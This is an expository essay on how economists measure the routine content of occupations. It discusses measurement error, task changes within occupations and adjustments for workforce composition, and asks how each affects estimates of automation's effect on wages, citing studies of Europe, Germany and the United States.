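Many studies of Europe, including the one by Goos and colleagues, use American task scores, which is reasonable only if a bookkeeper in Spain does much the same work as one in Ohio. Haslberger's separate scores for 15 EU countries give some idea of the risk. The rank correlation between two countries' routine scores averages 0.78, but it is as high as 0.95 for Austria and Spain and only 0.41 for Greece and Luxembourg. The average correlation between one country's ranking and an index that pools all 15 is higher, at 0.87, so a pooled index is usually a safer substitute than another single country's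 scores.

Some evidence also supports using American scores in Europe. Górka and colleagues, who use O*NET for European countries, cite Handel (2012), which found that American ratings and non-American skill surveys lead to very similar results for Europe. They also cite Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, which concluded in 2013 that the method is valid. The scores may well be good enough to show whether a workforce has moved towards less routine jobs. Estimating b requires more accurate scores because it depends on the differences between individual occupations, and wrong scores for a few large occupations can change the slope.

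Researchers then have to translate American occupation codes into ISCO codes, and the categories rarely match one to one. Van der Velde (2017) combines O*NET scores with European pay records in *Within occupation wage dispersion and the task content of jobs* and finds that conversion is especially difficult for countries that report only broad, two-digit occupation codes.

Revisions of ISCO cause further breaks. When European surveys switched to a new version in 2011, farm occupations appeared to involve much less analytical work than before. The new version also separated shop supervisors from sales assistants, which caused a large jump in measured routine cognitive work in retail. Górka and colleagues gave the older farm codes the scores of their newer equivalents and scored all shop workers as sales assistants. They then rescaled the earlier years so that the average and spread of each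 task score in 2010 matched those in 2011. This removes the artificial jump, but it would also remove any real change between those two years.

Conversion can distort pay as well as task scores. In Haslberger's American data, "teaching associate professionals" are among the three lowest-paid groups, which happens in no other country in the sample. Haslberger suspects the conversion is the cause, because the American group consists largely of childcare workers and teaching assistants, while elsewhere it usually includes some teachers.

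### What follows for Haslberger's wage results

Haslberger used the new index to study where routine occupations rank by pay. The wage data come from the Luxembourg Income Study and cover ten countries between 1995 and 2013. They record annual labour income because hourly pay is available for only a few countries. As a result, occupations with many part-timers look worse paid than they are.

In Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States, the most routine occupations cluster near the middle of the pay ranking. In Chile, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Slovenia and Spain, they are nearer the bottom. Employment polarised in all four countries in the first group. It shifted towards better-paid occupations in every country in the second group except Hungary. Haslberger concludes that the same loss of routine jobs shrinks the middle of the pay ranking in some countries and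 the bottom in others.

With Autor and Dorn's index instead, routine jobs still cluster in the middle of the pay distribution in the same four countries, and slightly so in the Czech Republic and Spain. But this result concerns pay levels, and estimates of wage growth may be more sensitive to the choice of index.

The thesis also tests whether industrial robots affect relative pay, using 150 annual observations from 20 OECD countries between 1993 and 2016. It compares average pay in highly routine manufacturing occupations with pay in other occupations of medium or high routine intensity. The manufacturing group earned about 19 per cent more on average. Haslberger expected robots to widen this gap by making the remaining factory workers more productive, but the gap was 0.43 standard deviations smaller when the number of robots per manufacturing worker was one standard deviation higher. The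 gap was also smaller when temporary workers had stricter protection, which Haslberger had predicted because temporary contracts are more common outside manufacturing.

The robot result is fragile. It is not statistically significant without controls for trade, capital flows and the size of the industrial sector. It also changes sign if Haslberger leaves out a correction for robots that the source data don't assign to any industry. Without this correction, the data include no manufacturing robots in the United States before 2004.

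Most clerks work outside industry, so they belong to the comparison group whether an index rates their work as highly or moderately routine. The choice of index therefore matters less here than one might expect. Because clerks are in the comparison group, the pay gap would not reflect automation that lowered factory and clerical pay by the same proportion.

### How errors in the index change the estimate

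Write the basic regression as y = a + bx + u, where x is an occupation's true routine intensity, y is its wage growth and u is the error term. Researchers don't observe x. They observe an index x* = x + e, where e is a random error unrelated to x and u. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the index and wage growth, divided by the variance of the index. Because e has nothing to do with wage growth, the covariance is still b × var(x). But the errors make the index more spread out, so its variance rises to var(x) + var(e). In a large sample, the estimate is therefore

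estimated b = b × var(x) / [var(x) + var(e)] = b × reliability

Reliability is the share of the index's variance that reflects true differences between occupations. If true routine intensity has a variance of 1 and measurement error has a variance of 2/3, reliability is 0.6. A true effect of −10 per cent for each unit of routine intensity then appears as −6 per cent. Economists call this shrinkage attenuation.

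The loss looks smaller if researchers rescale the noisy index to a standard deviation of 1, as many do. One standard deviation of the noisy index is wider than one of the true scores, so the estimate is multiplied by the square root of reliability and shrinks from −10 to about −7.7 per cent. The same errors therefore shrink effects reported per standard deviation and effects reported per unit of a fixed scale by different amounts.

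Haslberger's figures give a rough estimate of how much error comes from small samples alone. The variance of true routine scores between occupations is about 0.034, and the variance among workers in the same occupation is about 0.347. With n interviews per occupation, the error variance of an occupation's average score is 0.347/n. A survey of 1,000 workers, spread evenly over 26 occupations, has about 38 interviews per occupation and a reliability of 0.79. With 15 interviews per occupation, reliability falls to 0.6.

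Haslberger combines four survey years, which gives an average of about 190 interviews per occupation in each country and a reliability of about 0.95. Small occupations have far fewer interviews, but sampling error alone probably can't explain why two countries' rankings correlate at only 0.78. Either the work differs between countries, or people answer the questions differently.

Random error cannot turn a true negative effect into a positive one, except by chance in a small sample. Errors that are related to pay can. If e is still unrelated to x but is related to u, the formula gains a second term:

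estimated b = b × reliability + cov(e, u) / var(x*)

The second term may be positive or negative. In the example above, a term of −5 percentage points would turn the true effect of −6 into −11, and a term of +7 would turn it into +1.

Errors in measuring how routine occupations are can bias the estimated effect of routine work on pay in either direction. If an index gives low-status jobs high scores because they are tedious, and their pay falls because governments let the minimum wage decline, the estimate will wrongly attribute that fall to routine work. If an index overstates how routine clerical work is, and clerks' pay rises because more of them have degrees, the estimate will move towards zero or become positive. An outdated score can cause either problem, depending on which occupations have changed. It is therefore unsafe to assume that every weak estimate understates a strong effect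 because of bad data.

### What occupation averages hide

People with the same job title differ widely in how much routine work they do. In Haslberger's data, differences between occupations account for only about 9 per cent of the variance in individual routine scores, compared with 26 per cent for complexity. (The thesis also gives a figure of 24 per cent for routine work, but that is a ratio of standard deviations.)

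Agasisti and colleagues found something similar in the PIAAC interviews, which cover about 65,000 workers in some 20 OECD countries. Workers' personal traits and their country explain 5 per cent of the variation in routine scores, and adding 113 detailed occupations raises this only to 8 per cent. For manual tasks, adding occupations raises the share explained from 22 to 38 per cent.

They then estimated how hourly wages vary with each worker's own tasks, comparing people within the same country. The table shows the approximate percentage difference in pay for a task score one standard deviation higher.

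| Type of task | Comparing tasks only (%) | Same occupation, schooling, literacy and other traits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +18.8 | +7.0 |
| Routine | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Manual | −12.5 | −4.6 |

Routine tasks have almost no relation to pay, and the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By country, only Austria and the Nordic countries show small pay losses. The pay premium for abstract tasks ranges from 2.5 per cent in Sweden to 10 per cent in Slovakia, and tends to be larger where incomes are more unequal and fewer workers are covered by collective agreements.

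When Agasisti and colleagues included both a worker's own routine score and the average score of that worker's occupation, pay was about 3 per cent lower for each 0.1-point rise in the occupation's average. The worker's own score still made almost no difference. After they adjusted for sex, age, migration and time in the job, the occupational penalty was 1.6 per cent. The routine penalty therefore shows up when comparing occupations, but not when comparing colleagues. It may not come from the tasks themselves, because people in the same occupation often share other things that affect pay, such as schooling, which these estimates leave out.

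Random error may explain part of the contrast, because one person's answers contain much more of it than an occupation's average. A bigger problem is that the PIAAC index oddly ranks professionals as more routine than machine operators, so it could easily miss a real pay penalty for routine work. The survey also measures pay at only one date, and workers choose occupations that reward what they are good at, so Agasisti and colleagues don't interpret the estimates as effects of the tasks.

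Broad occupation codes don't always hide important changes in pay. For Chile and Germany, Haslberger recalculated wage trends in broad occupations while holding constant the mix of detailed occupations inside them. In most of the broad groups, pay would have changed by nearly as much as it actually did. But this check can't show whether people with the same detailed job title do different work.

Van der Velde examined pay inequality within occupations, using more than 25 million observations from EU employers' records for 2002, 2006 and 2010. The version published in 2020 extends the data to 2014 and attributes around half of total wage inequality across Europe to differences within occupations. In most estimates in the earlier version, the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th was about 7 to 10 per cent smaller in occupations that were one standard deviation more routine.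 In one estimate with fuller controls for the make-up of the workforce, the difference fell to 1 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

One proposed reason is that skill makes less difference to output in routine work, so a fast worker earns little more than a slow one. But when van der Velde looks at each type of task separately, pay is less unequal in occupations with more manual work, whether routine or not, and slightly more unequal in those with more routine cognitive work. A single routine index hides the main divide, which is between manual and non-manual jobs.

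Van der Velde gives everyone in an occupation the same task score, so these estimates can't show whether its workers are paid differently because they do different tasks. Visintin and colleagues' *Task implementation heterogeneity and wage dispersion* (2015) tested this directly and found that pay varies more in occupations where workers differ more in how intensively they carry out their tasks. According to van der Velde, these differences are linked to only about 5 per cent of the variation in wage inequality.

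## When the tasks of an occupation change

An accurate score can still go out of date. In the surveys that Bachmann and colleagues used, routine tasks fell from 68 per cent of the activities reported by West German men in finance and accounting in 1985 to 14 per cent in 2006, as the work shifted largely to investigating, advising and organising.

Most research on routine work and pay has given each occupation one fixed score. Ross (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change*, criticised earlier studies for relying almost exclusively on a single snapshot of task content.

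### What a fixed score does to the estimate

Suppose wage growth depends on how routine an occupation was at the start, x, and on how much its routine intensity changed afterwards, Δx:

wage growth = a + b × x + c × Δx + error

If occupations that shed routine work gain in pay, c is negative. A researcher who has only the starting score has to leave out Δx. If the error is unrelated to x and Δx, the fitted slope in a large sample is

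estimated b = b + c × d

where d is the slope of a line relating Δx to x. When the most routine occupations shed the most routine work, d is negative, so c × d is positive and pulls a negative estimate towards zero. With b = −10 per cent, c = −20 per cent and d = −0.4, the researcher would find a penalty of only 2 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure correctly describes how pay changed in occupations that began as routine, but it is a poor measure of how pay for routine work changed, because some of these occupations came to involve little of that work.

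American employment figures show the same bias. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2022), in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, matched the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to O*NET to get updated routine-intensity scores for 322 occupations between 1980 and 2010. When the regression included only the initial score, each additional unit of routine intensity was associated with 0.47 lower growth in log employment. When they added the change in the score, the figure was 0.63, so the fixed score alone had missed about a quarter of the association.

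### How much of the decline took place within occupations

The size of the bias depends on how much occupations change. Researchers measure this by splitting the change in the average routine content of work into two parts:

change in average = Σ s_j × ΔT_j + Σ Δs_j × T_j

The first sum is the change within occupations, where s_j is occupation j's initial share of employment and ΔT_j is the change in its routine content. The second sum is the change between occupations. It multiplies the change in each occupation's employment share by that occupation's final routine content.

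Suppose half of all workers are bookkeepers, whose work is 60 per cent routine, and half are managers, whose work is 20 per cent routine. On average, work is 40 per cent routine. Bookkeepers then fall to 40 per cent of workers, and their work becomes only 40 per cent routine. The average falls by 12 points, 10 from the change within bookkeeping and 2 from the shift of workers between occupations. With the original scores for each occupation, the measured fall would be only 4 points.

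*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) measured both parts using 7.8 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1950 and 2000. It counted words that describe each type of task, such as "bookkeeping" and "calculating" for routine cognitive work, and used a language model to add words that appear in similar contexts. Routine cognitive words fell from 1.89 to 0.85 per thousand words, and routine manual words fell from 0.97 to 0.06.

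All of the decline in routine cognitive tasks and 85 per cent of the decline in routine manual tasks took place within detailed occupations. Across all five types of task, routine and non-routine, 88 per cent of the change was within occupations. The share was also 88 per cent when Atalay and colleagues compared individual job titles, so the result doesn't come from grouping different jobs under one code.

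Machinists are one example. Advertisements for machinists rarely mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980, but mentioned them 1.7 times per thousand words in the 1990s. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, words for routine manual tasks fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per thousand, while words for analytic tasks nearly doubled in frequency.

Computers can't explain the whole shift. About nine-tenths of the fall in words for routine cognitive tasks had happened by 1970, before computers were common in offices. Employers may have reorganised the work for other reasons, or stopped listing duties that applicants took for granted. Newspaper advertisements also under-represent factory and construction jobs, and they describe vacancies instead of the jobs people already hold. When Atalay and colleagues estimated the tasks of all existing jobs, more than four-fifths of the change still occurred within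 job titles.

Consoli and colleagues found a much lower share. In their data, only 37 per cent of the decline in routine intensity between 1980 and 2010 took place within occupations, although the share was about two-thirds in the 1990s. The two studies cover different periods and use different sources. The analysts who assigned the scores in the first O*NET release used the old Dictionary as a reference, so the scores could hide changes that had already occurred. Both studies find enough change within occupations to make a score from 1980 unreliable by 2010, but the size of that change remains very uncertain.

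*The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same team, shows how much using fixed task scores can affect an analysis of pay inequality. Among American men working full-time, the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to earnings at the 10th rose by 42 log points, or about 52 per cent, between 1960 and 2000. Changes in the tasks of men's jobs accounted for 23 of the 42 points when the scores could change over time, but only 4 when the scores stayed fixed. This accounting exercise puts implicit prices on tasks, so it does not establish that the new tasks caused the rise in inequality.

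### Pay in initially routine occupations in West Germany

Bachmann and colleagues published their detailed estimates for West Germany in 2022. The journal version, *How Important are Within-Occupation Task Changes for Wage Growth?* (Bachmann, Demir and colleagues, 2026), has the same conclusions.

They took data on tasks from the German surveys that Pikos and Thomsen also used, and wages from a 2 per cent sample of social insurance records, which follow the same people from year to year. They restricted the sample to men working full-time in West Germany between 1985 and 2010, which left 5.2 million yearly observations. In a research brief on the study, Germany's Institute for Employment Research, IAB (2026), explains that relatively few women had jobs in the 1980s, which makes comparisons over time difficult, and that the surveys include too few women to estimate their tasks separately.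 The wage series stops in 2010 because the occupation codes then changed. Leaving out women is a serious limitation in a study of office work because it excludes most secretaries and typists.

Bachmann and colleagues calculated the shares of each surveyed man's reported activities that were routine, non-routine manual and non-routine cognitive (analytic and interactive tasks combined). They averaged these shares within 53 occupational fields and classed the fields with the highest routine shares in 1985, which covered about a third of employment, as initially routine. They then divided these fields into three groups by how much their cognitive share had grown by 2006.

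The wage equation has this form:

log wage of worker i in year t = θ_jt + γ_ij + controls + error

The term γ_ij is a constant for each man in each occupation group, and it accounts for his lasting abilities and how well they pay in that kind of work. The term θ_jt therefore shows how pay changed for men who stayed in group j. Bachmann and colleagues measure it relative to 1985 and to men in non-routine manual occupations, such as builders, drivers and cleaners.

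| Group of occupations | Routine share of tasks, 1985 to 2006 (%) | Cognitive share of tasks, 1985 to 2006 (%) | Relative wage growth, 1985–2010 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially routine, large rise in cognitive tasks | 49 to 20 | 36 to 66 | +26.3 |
| Initially routine, moderate rise | 65 to 56 | 9 to 18 | −0.6 |
| Initially routine, smallest rise | 58 to 53 | 13 to 17 | +4.6 |
| Non-routine cognitive | 30 to 19 | 58 to 70 | +30.2 |

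The wage figures are differences in logs, which slightly understate large percentage gains: 26.3 corresponds to about 30 per cent.

When Bachmann and colleagues treated all initially routine occupations as one group, relative wage growth was 10.3 per cent, with no sign of a penalty. This is close to the weighted average of the three groups, about 10.5 per cent. The groups are about the same size, so the pooled figure describes none of them well.

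The paper refers to "substantial wage penalties" in occupations that stayed routine, but the penalties are only relative to better-paid work. By 2010, men in these occupations had fallen 22 to 27 points behind those in the occupations that changed most, and 26 to 31 points behind those in non-routine cognitive work. They were 3 to 4 per cent behind builders and cleaners in 1993 but had roughly caught up by 2010. The estimates don't show whether these men's real wages fell.

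The groups are also based on how much cognitive tasks grew, so they don't neatly match how much routine work each occupation lost. Among bakers and confectioners, the routine share fell from 82 to 51 per cent, but much of what replaced it was manual, so they are in the group with a moderate rise in cognitive tasks. Spinners and rope-makers are in the group with the largest rise, although their routine share fell only from 63 to 57 per cent. The largest changes were in office occupations: accounting, commercial office work, and work as a secretary, typist or telephone operator.

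### Tests for composition and cohort effects

The tasks of these occupations may have changed because employers hired more graduates, who do more cognitive work and earn more. Hiring better-paid people does not by itself raise θ_jt, however, because the wage equation uses data on the same men over time.

Bachmann and colleagues split the growth in cognitive tasks into two parts, one due to changes in men's education and the other to changes in what men with a given education did. The cognitive share grew by 20.5 points more in the group of occupations that changed most than in the group with the smallest rise. Changes in education explained only 1.4 points of this gap. Nearly all of it arose because educated men in the changing occupations did more cognitive tasks than similarly educated men had done before.

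The wage estimates showed essentially the same pattern when repeated for manufacturing alone and when repeated without university graduates. The pattern also held when the pay advantage of education was allowed to change from year to year, though this change was assumed to be equal in all occupations.

A cohort effect would arise if young men entered modernised jobs at rising pay while older colleagues kept doing the old tasks and fell behind in pay. To test for this, Bachmann and colleagues took men aged 25 to 34 and men aged 35 to 50 in 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000, and tracked their wages for up to ten years. In both age groups and from every starting year, pay rose in the occupations that changed most and fell in those that stayed routine, both relative to non-routine manual work. Younger men had faster wage growth, but the two age groups did similar tasks. In 2006, for example, routine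 tasks made up 32 per cent of younger men's work and 30 per cent of older men's.

### Did the new tasks raise pay?

These tests make it unlikely that the pay gap comes only from different people entering the jobs. They don't show that changing an occupation's tasks raises its pay, because the occupations that changed were different from the start. In the late 1980s, about 6 per cent of the men in them had a degree, compared with less than half a per cent in the occupations that stayed routine. The men in the occupations that changed also earned roughly 8 to 15 per cent more and did much more cognitive work. Employers may have found it easier to give new tasks to people who were capable of them, and pay for such people might have risen anyway. The constant γ_ij accounts for a man's lasting ability, but not for an increase in what employers pay for it.

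The men could also have become more skilled. In a German household survey, among men in the occupations that changed most, the share who took employer-supported courses rose from 9.5 per cent in 1989 to 23.4 per cent in 1993. Bachmann and colleagues consider training a likely reason for the wage growth but don't estimate its effect on pay. They acknowledge that θ_jt includes any skills men gain on the job. Part of the 26 per cent may therefore be payment for more skill, in which case the skill price rose by less.

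Growing demand is another possible cause. IAB reports that employment rose slightly in the initially routine occupations that changed most and fell in those that changed little. A firm with growing sales can afford to raise pay, buy software and train its staff at the same time, and the wage equation controls for industry and region but not for firm. Factory workers may also have faced more foreign competition than clerks. The manufacturing estimates only partly solve this problem, since a clerk and a machine operator in the same industry don't compete with the same workers abroad.

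The estimates also look more precise than they are. Their standard errors treat each man as a separate piece of evidence, but there are only 18 initially routine occupational fields, six in each group, so an unrelated event affecting German accountants could noticeably change the result.

American evidence on pay is mixed. Consoli and colleagues compared workers of the same age, education and sex in the same industry. Among occupations that were equally routine at the start, they found that pay grew faster between 1980 and 2010 in those that lost more routine work. This was mainly true in the 2000s, when clerical and blue-collar occupations lost routine work fastest. They warn that their estimates for employment are not causal, because skilled workers may choose occupations that are becoming less routine. The same problem affects the estimates for pay.

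Ross followed individual Americans between 2004 and 2013 and found that the pay advantage of abstract over routine tasks did not appear when tasks changed within an occupation. Ten years may be too short for pay to adjust, or the gains in the longer studies may partly reflect who moved into the changing occupations. The kind of routine work that disappears could also matter, which is why Autor and Thompson measure the tasks removed from an occupation separately from those added.

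## Changes in who holds the jobs: education, age and sex

An occupation's average pay can change because different people do the work, even if the tasks stay the same. The third of the five premises for inferring automation from pay is that average pay tracks the price of the occupation's labour. Censuses and surveys record schooling, age and sex, so researchers can test the premise against changes in these traits.

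### Splitting a change in average pay

We can split the change in an occupation's average wage in the same way as the change in routine content, but by type of worker, such as people with and without a degree:

change in average wage = Σ s_g × Δw_g + Σ Δs_g × w_g

The first sum is the change in pay for the same type of worker, and the second is the composition effect, which comes from the change in the mix of workers. Here s_g is type g's initial share of workers, and w_g is its final wage.

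Suppose an occupation has 50 workers without a degree, who earn 15 dollars an hour, and 50 with a degree, who earn 25. The average wage is 20 dollars. Automation then cuts everyone's pay by 10 per cent, to 13.50 and 22.50 dollars, and 40 of the workers without degrees leave. The remaining 60 workers earn 21 dollars on average, so the average has risen by 5 per cent although every wage fell.

If workers with and without degrees had left in equal proportions, the average would have fallen by 2 dollars to 18 dollars, matching the 10 per cent pay cut. But the share of workers with degrees rose from a half to five-sixths, which added 3 dollars to the average.

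The same split applies to the slope b in the basic regression. Because actual wage growth is the sum of the two parts, the slope for actual growth is exactly the sum of the slopes for each part:

b for average pay = b for the same kind of worker + b for the mix

If pay for the same kind of worker grows 5 points less in occupations that are one standard deviation more routine, but changes in workers' education, age and sex add 4 points to average pay growth there, the basic regression gives a penalty of only 1 point.

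### Why shrinking occupations grow older

This bias matters only if the mix changes differently in routine occupations than elsewhere. *This Job is "Getting Old"* (Autor and Dorn, 2009) gives reasons to expect this. People build up skills specific to their occupation, so an experienced bookkeeper has more to lose by leaving than a new one. Young people have little reason to enter a declining occupation, and employers may stop hiring them for it. The workforce therefore gets older as the occupation shrinks. Older workers usually earn more than beginners, so average pay can rise even if pay falls at every age.

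Autor and Dorn tested the first part of this argument with US census data on 330 occupations between 1980 and 2005. The average worker's age rose by 3.3 years over the period as the baby boomers grew older. It rose by a further 0.78 years in occupations whose share of total employment fell by one percentage point, a very large decline given that the average occupation has only about 0.3 per cent of employment.

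The average age of workers also rose faster in routine occupations. For each additional standard deviation of routine intensity in 1980, average age rose by an extra 0.55 years, the share of workers under 30 fell by an extra 1.5 percentage points, and the share aged 55 to 64 rose by an extra 1.1 points. The index used here compares routine work only with manual work, while the later version also includes abstract tasks.

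These differences are too small to hide a large pay penalty. If pay rises by 1 to 2 per cent with each year of age, an extra 0.55 years adds only about 0.5 to 1 per cent to average pay over the 25 years. The estimates imply about 1.7 years of extra ageing, or roughly 2 to 3 per cent more pay, even for an occupation that was two standard deviations more routine than average and also lost a full point of employment share. Ageing could therefore hide a penalty of 2 to 3 per cent, but not one of 20 per cent.

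Changes in education may matter more, because graduates earn so much more than others. If graduates earn 50 log points more than their colleagues, a rise of 10 percentage points in their share raises average pay by 5 log points. Autor and Dorn also compared 722 local labour markets and found that where routine work had been common, its share of employment fell more among people with no college education than among those who had attended college. They suggest that the less educated people in routine occupations do more of the routine tasks, which makes them easier to replace. Replacing them would leave a better-educated workforce, as in the example above.

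Growing occupations tend to take in less experienced people, which holds down average pay in those occupations. A regression that compares shrinking occupations with growing ones can therefore understate the routine penalty, because changes in who holds the jobs raise average pay in the shrinking occupations and lower it in the growing ones.

### How researchers adjust for the mix

The simplest adjustment is to hold the mix of workers constant. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020), which studies wages by sector in OECD countries, calculates average pay for each age and education group, then combines the groups using the same shares every year. In the example, any fixed set of shares would correctly show the 10 per cent cut. But this method needs enough people of every type in every year, which is hard to achieve with hundreds of occupations.

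Autor and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, use regressions instead, in a study of how inventions affected American occupations between 1940 and 2018. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, use the resulting wage data for 1980 to 2018 and describe the procedure:

1. Take all workers in one year and divide them into eight groups: men and women who are White, Black, Hispanic or of another race or ethnicity.
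2. Within each group, estimate how log hourly wages vary with schooling and age. The equation includes age and age squared, so that pay can rise quickly early in a career and level off later, and this pattern can differ by level of schooling. It does not include occupation.
3. Use the equations to predict each worker's wage. The prediction for a bookkeeper is what people of the same sex, race or ethnicity, schooling and age typically earn across the whole economy.
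4. Average the predictions in each occupation, giving more weight to people who work more hours.
5. Repeat these steps for the later year, and subtract the growth in the occupation's predicted wage from the growth in its actual wage.

The result is composition-adjusted wage growth. In the example, the average log wage rises by 6.5 log points. Suppose graduates earn the same premium in the rest of the economy as in this occupation, and pay elsewhere doesn't change. Predicted pay then rises by 17.0 log points because more workers have degrees. Adjusted growth is 6.5 − 17.0 = −10.5 log points, which is a 10 per cent cut.

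### What the adjustment changes in practice

*New Frontiers* estimates the effects of automation innovations, which take over tasks in an occupation, and augmentation innovations, which create new work for people in it. The study measures an occupation's exposure to each by matching the text of patents to descriptions of the work. It uses breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to isolate changes in technology that were not a response to what was happening in the occupation.

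The study reports effects on employment and on the wage bill, which is employment multiplied by average pay. Subtracting the employment effect from the wage bill effect gives the effect on average pay. The table shows the percentage change per decade for an occupation with 10 per cent more exposure than another in the same industry and broad occupational group.

| Type of innovation | Employment | Average wage | Part predicted by workers' traits | Adjusted wage |
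|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | −0.42 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Augmentation | +0.36 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Automation lowered employment, but average pay in the exposed occupations rose slightly. About 60 per cent of this rise came from changes in the schooling, age, sex and race of the workers. In occupations exposed to augmentation, the mix of workers changed in the opposite direction, so average pay rose less than it would have if the mix had stayed the same.

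*New Frontiers* concludes from this pattern that changes in the workforce mask negative effects of automation on wages. The figures only partly support that conclusion, because the adjustment makes the rise in pay smaller but does not turn it into a fall. *New Frontiers* acknowledges in a footnote that automation did not reduce wage bills by more than it reduced employment. In a simpler version of the estimates, without the earlier patents or the controls for broad occupational groups, the adjusted effect on pay is just below zero, at −0.007 per cent. The study gives no margin of error for these differences, which are small compared with the uncertainty in the employment and wage-bill estimates.

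Changes in workers' recorded traits therefore partly explain why automation and pay are only weakly linked in these data. Where automation was more intense, employment clearly fell, but pay for people with the same recorded traits hardly changed.

The adjustment can change other estimates more. In Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon's study, it raised the estimated association between how distinctive an occupation's tasks are and its wage growth from 0.07 to 0.28.

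### What the adjustment misses

*New Frontiers* describes its adjustment as imperfect. The adjustment can't account for ability that the census doesn't record, and the study cites evidence that shrinking occupations tend to keep people who earn a lot for their level of experience. Age is also only a rough measure of experience, especially for people who have spent years out of work or caring for children. Two people aged 45 with the same degree get the same prediction even if one has been a bookkeeper for twenty years and the other started last month.

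The predictions also assume that schooling and age have the same effect on wages in every occupation. If experience raises wages a lot in skilled factory work but little in cleaning, the adjustment will subtract too little for ageing factory workers and too much for ageing cleaners.

### When the adjustment removes an effect of automation

Controlling for schooling can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. *New Frontiers* estimates its regressions separately for each year, so an occupation's predicted wage changes when the pay of graduates or other groups changes across the economy, even if the occupation's workforce stays the same.

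Suppose automation lowers pay by 10 per cent for everyone without a degree and leaves graduates' pay unchanged. Average pay then falls by about 9 per cent in an occupation where 90 per cent of workers have no degree, and by about 1 per cent in one where 10 per cent have none. Automation causes the whole 8-point difference, but predicted wages fall by the same amounts, so adjusted growth is zero in both occupations and the penalty disappears. *The Race between Technology and Woman* holds the mix of workers in each sector constant, and doing the same for each occupation would preserve the difference.

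In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), allowing the pay advantage of education to change over time reduces the estimated wage effect of automation by about a quarter. The paper leaves this control out of its preferred estimates. That choice is right if automation raised the relative pay of educated workers, because the control would then remove a real effect. But if the advantage grew because the supply of graduates failed to keep up with demand for reasons unrelated to automation, leaving out the control exaggerates the effect of automation by up to a third.

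Automation may also change the mix of workers. If software takes over data entry and employers then hire graduates to investigate discrepancies, automation has caused the resulting rise in average pay. Researchers should subtract that rise to measure the change in the price of a given worker's labour, as in testing the third premise, but the adjusted figure no longer measures automation's full effect on the occupation's average pay.

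### When more women enter an occupation

A change in the share of women in an occupation can affect its average pay in two ways. Women earn less than men on average, so the average falls as their share rises, even if nobody's pay changes. Pay may also fall for both men and women if employers value the work less once they see it as women's work.

Murphy and Oesch report in *The Feminization of Occupations and Change in Wages* that women's share of accountants in Germany rose from 10 to 43 per cent between 1991 and 2010. If female accountants earned 20 per cent less than male ones throughout, this change alone would lower the occupation's average pay by about 7 per cent.

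The adjustment in *New Frontiers* removes this kind of fall by predicting wages separately for men and women. But it removes the fall whatever the reason for the pay gap. If an employer replaces men with equally skilled women and pays them less, the adjustment attributes the fall in pay to the change in the workforce.

Murphy and Oesch studied whether pay also falls for the people already in an occupation. They used household panels that interview the same people every year, covering 1991 to 2009 in Britain, 1991 to 2010 in Germany and 1999 to 2011 in Switzerland. They sorted jobs into 84 occupations and estimated an equation of this form separately for men and women:

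log monthly wage of worker i in year t = β × share of women in the occupation + controls + α_i + error

As in the German wage equation, a constant for each person (α_i, an individual fixed effect) accounts for lasting differences between people. β therefore depends only on how a person's pay changes when the share of women in their occupation changes, either because they move to another occupation or because more women enter their current one.

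The table shows the estimated pay difference, in log points, between an all-female and an all-male occupation. All the estimates control for working hours, the year and the occupation's share of employment.

| Group | Comparing different people | Following the same people | Same people, with full controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| British women | −28 | −15 | −12 |
| British men | −12 | −13 | −13 |
| German women | −29 | −5 | −3 |
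| German men | +6 | −5 | −2 |
| Swiss women | −29 | −14 | −6 |
| Swiss men | −8 | −4 | −1 |

For women, much of the apparent wage penalty comes from who works in these occupations. When Murphy and Oesch follow the same people over time, the penalty falls by about half in Britain and Switzerland and by more than four-fifths in Germany. With full controls, the British penalty remains large, but the Swiss estimate for women is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

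The article's abstract gives losses of 13 per cent in Britain, 7 per cent in Switzerland and 3 per cent in Germany. Murphy and Oesch's 2015 working paper of the same title gave 12, 6 and 3 per cent, which match the estimates for women in the last column. The higher British figure may come from the way the article converts logs to percentages. In a footnote, an estimate of −0.15 becomes a 16 per cent drop in pay, but the correct figure is 14 per cent. Converted correctly, the estimate of −0.12 for British women is a drop of about 11 per cent.

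Pay changes little until women make up about 60 per cent of an occupation. Above that level, British women earn about 5 per cent less than in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are women, and German men and women earn about 2 per cent less. Women still made up well under 60 per cent of German accountants in 2010, so their entry probably had little effect on an individual accountant's pay.

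The full controls include a worker's own education and training, the average education of people in the occupation and, in Britain and Switzerland, the share of them who receive training. The German estimates instead use workers' reports of the training their jobs require. Adding these measures of job-specific skill cut the penalty for Swiss women from 14 to 7 log points but barely changed it in Britain. Murphy and Oesch also controlled for housework, children, overtime, industry and firm size. They found a penalty among women without children too, which is hard to explain by mothers choosing less demanding jobs.

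They conclude that employers undervalue work done mainly by women. They don't measure employers' attitudes directly but infer them from the part of the penalty that their controls don't explain. Their best supporting evidence is that the penalty was larger in the private sector, where employers have more freedom to set pay. In Britain the private-sector penalty was twice as large as the public-sector one, and in Germany and Switzerland they found no penalty in the public sector.

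Murphy and Oesch do not control for how routine an occupation's tasks are. They use an occupation's share of employment to account for changes in demand, but that share also depends on how many people want the work. Someone who moves from a mostly male technical job to a mostly female office job also changes tasks, so part of the estimated wage penalty could reflect falling demand for routine office work. The contrast between the private and public sectors doesn't rule this out, since private employers can also cut pay more freely when software reduces their need for clerks.

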